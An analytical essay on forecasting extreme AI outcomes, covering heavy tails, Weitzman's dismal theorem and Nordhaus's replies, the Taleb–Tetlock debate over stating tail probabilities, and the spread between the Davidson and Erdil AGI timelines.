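Many forecasts about AI concern yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model will prove a particular Erdős conjecture by the end of 2027, or whether software will meet Davidson's definition of AGI by 2036. Others concern quantities, such as the time horizon in 2030, the effect of AGI on economic output, or the damage from the worst AI accident of the next decade. A good record on yes-or-no questions is therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast the size of AI's effects.

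The timing of an event can be forecast as a set of yes-or-no questions, by giving the probability that it will have happened by each year. The median date is when that probability reaches 50%. Timing can also be forecast as a quantity, such as the average waiting time. Under the Lindy rule with α = 1, that average is infinite, although the median is finite.

Turning a quantity into a yes-or-no question takes care. Taleb objects to forecasts of an economic "collapse" because a heavy-tailed quantity has no typical extreme size, so the word could mean anything from a bad recession to ruin. Forecasts that AI will "transform" the economy have the same problem unless they name a threshold. Even with a threshold, such as 10% annual growth, readers can't tell whether the forecaster expects 11% or 100% if growth passes it.

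### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Some people conclude that when the tail is uncertain, nobody can dismiss extreme outcomes, and that these may matter more than everything else. The economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known mathematical argument for this view in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He considers how much people today should sacrifice to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the distant future.

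An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people when they are poorer. Economists often take its value to be C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much. The quantity to calculate is the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures.

If ln C is normal with a known standard deviation, the average value of an extra unit of C is finite. If people have to estimate the standard deviation from limited past data, their forecast for ln C follows a Student t distribution. Each fall of 1 in ln C multiplies the value of an extra unit by e^η, but under the Student t the probability of a large fall shrinks only as a power of its size. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average is infinite for every positive η and any finite amount of data. Weitzman called this result the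 dismal theorem. It implies that a society should give up almost everything to remove a catastrophic risk, however unlikely the catastrophe.

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, replied in several papers. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepts that the choice of distribution is important but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he sets out three main objections.

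- The formula C^(−η) has absurd consequences near zero. With η above 1, it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000.
- Scientists know more than a sample of past values. Physics and the climate record put an upper limit on how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide can cause, which Nordhaus places at around 12°C. With such a limit, the infinity disappears.
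- The theorem compares no policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they make no difference to the choice between policies, even if they dominate the expected loss.

Nordhaus also looked for a sufficiently heavy tail in economic history. If 1/C has a Pareto tail with exponent α, the average of C^(−η) is finite as long as α is above η. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimated an α of 4.22 for all large falls in output, but only about 2.3 for the 30 largest in a related sample. His climate model uses an η of 2, so the average is finite on both estimates, but the second is less than one standard error (0.43) above 2. These are also disasters in single countries, some of which could still trade with others or receive aid.

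Nordhaus suggests checking whether a conclusion stabilizes as the analyst includes increasingly rare events. The table applies this check to the average of a Pareto quantity with a minimum of 1, counting any value above a cap as equal to the cap.

| Cap | α = 2 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.99 | 4.7 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 7.0 | 199 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 8.5 | 1,999 |
| None | 2 | 11 | infinite |

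At α = 2, the tail beyond 100 contributes little to the average. At α = 1.1, it contributes more than half, though the average still eventually converges. At α = 0.5, the average depends entirely on the cap.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepts that any cap removes the infinity, but replies that the answer then depends on the cap, for which there is little evidence. He argues that an analyst who hides this dependence gives policymakers a false sense of precision. He doesn't claim that catastrophe is likely or that only drastic measures will do.

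Weitzman is right that leaving out extremes is as much a judgement as including them. But Nordhaus's point about policy makes it hard to use the theorem in arguments about AI. He lists "robotic enslavement" among other tail events that deserve attention, but a large expected loss from AI would not show that any particular measure reduces it. The benefits of AI may also be heavy-tailed. If the expected benefit and the expected loss are both infinite, their difference is undefined and can't justify either faster or slower development.

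### Whether anyone can do without the numbers

Other people argue that because the tail is uncertain, probabilities of extreme outcomes are unfounded and forecasters should stop giving them. They have good reason to call the tail uncertain. At an α of 1.1, changing the cap, which no data can determine, nearly doubles the average in the table. Taleb and colleagues add that small errors in a probability can become large errors in the expected loss, and they call the use of forecasting tournaments to assess such risks a "masquerade".

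In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the tournaments never had that purpose. The organisers chose questions about the near future that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes. Over four years and more than 400 such questions, Tetlock's team had error scores 25% to 70% lower than those of a control group, rival teams and a market of intelligence analysts. Tetlock and colleagues concede that this skill may disappear for very rare events, and that nobody has tested at what point it does.

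Their better argument is that people who refuse to give probabilities still use them. Taleb and colleagues want to limit precaution to serious systemic risks and exclude frivolous ones, but someone has to decide which are frivolous. Without some judgement of likelihood, anybody with a frightening enough story could block any technology, including the Large Hadron Collider. A government with a limited budget also implicitly ranks probabilities when it decides which threats to prepare for.

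People have a reason to state tail probabilities even when the numbers may be inaccurate. If someone states a probability of 1%, others can challenge the assumptions behind it and ask whether the decision would change at 0.1% or 10%. If it would not, the poor evidence for the exact figure does no harm.

Ordinary forecasts can also help indirectly with extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues suggest using questions about smaller, near-term events as early warnings. In AI, such a question might be whether, within the next six months, a developer will report a model that hides its misbehaviour. Forecasters can get feedback on questions like this, but not on the probability of a catastrophe.

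### How wide published timelines are

Forecasters who account for how little they know should have wide distributions for when human-level AI will arrive, and each should give a reasonable probability to the dates others favour. Davidson's and Erdil's forecasts are a useful test of this because both start from deliberately vague assumptions.

The table gives the dates implied by Davidson's central version, which counts years of research with N = 300, and by Erdil's assumption that success is equally likely at each of 15 tenfold increases in research compute. Erdil considered a thousandfold increase by 2030. The table extends that pace, a factor of ten every 20 months, through all 15 increases. It leaves out his allowance for errors in the model.

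| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, counting years | 2060 | 2383 | about 5300 |
| Erdil, at constant growth in compute | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 |

Davidson's distribution is extremely wide in years. Erdil's covers a factor of 10^15 in compute but only 25 years, because compute grows exponentially in the table. If growth slowed to a factor of ten every five years, the same beliefs about compute would cover 75 years. A forecaster who takes the growth of compute for granted can therefore be very uncertain about how much compute AI requires and still give a narrow range of dates.

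The two versions barely overlap. Davidson's gives less than a 5% chance of success by 2037, which is Erdil's median date. Davidson's also gives a 92% chance to dates after 2050, while Erdil's gives them no chance.

Davidson and Erdil both widened their forecasts to allow for mistakes in their methods, which narrows the gap. Davidson's final estimate was an 8% chance by 2036, with plausible values from 1% to 18%. On the assumptions in the table, Erdil's model gives 44% by 2036, or 22% after the same halving that he applied to his 2030 figure, which is still above Davidson's range.

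Overconfidence is only one possible explanation. Davidson wrote four years earlier and deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to the goal. Erdil's calculation concerns finding a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which differs slightly from Davidson's AGI. Two forecasts are also too few to show how most forecasters behave. But a reader who can't tell which method is better shouldn't adopt either distribution alone. Weighting the two final estimates equally gives a 15% chance of success by 2036, and keeps a substantial chance within a few decades as well as a long tail of much later dates.
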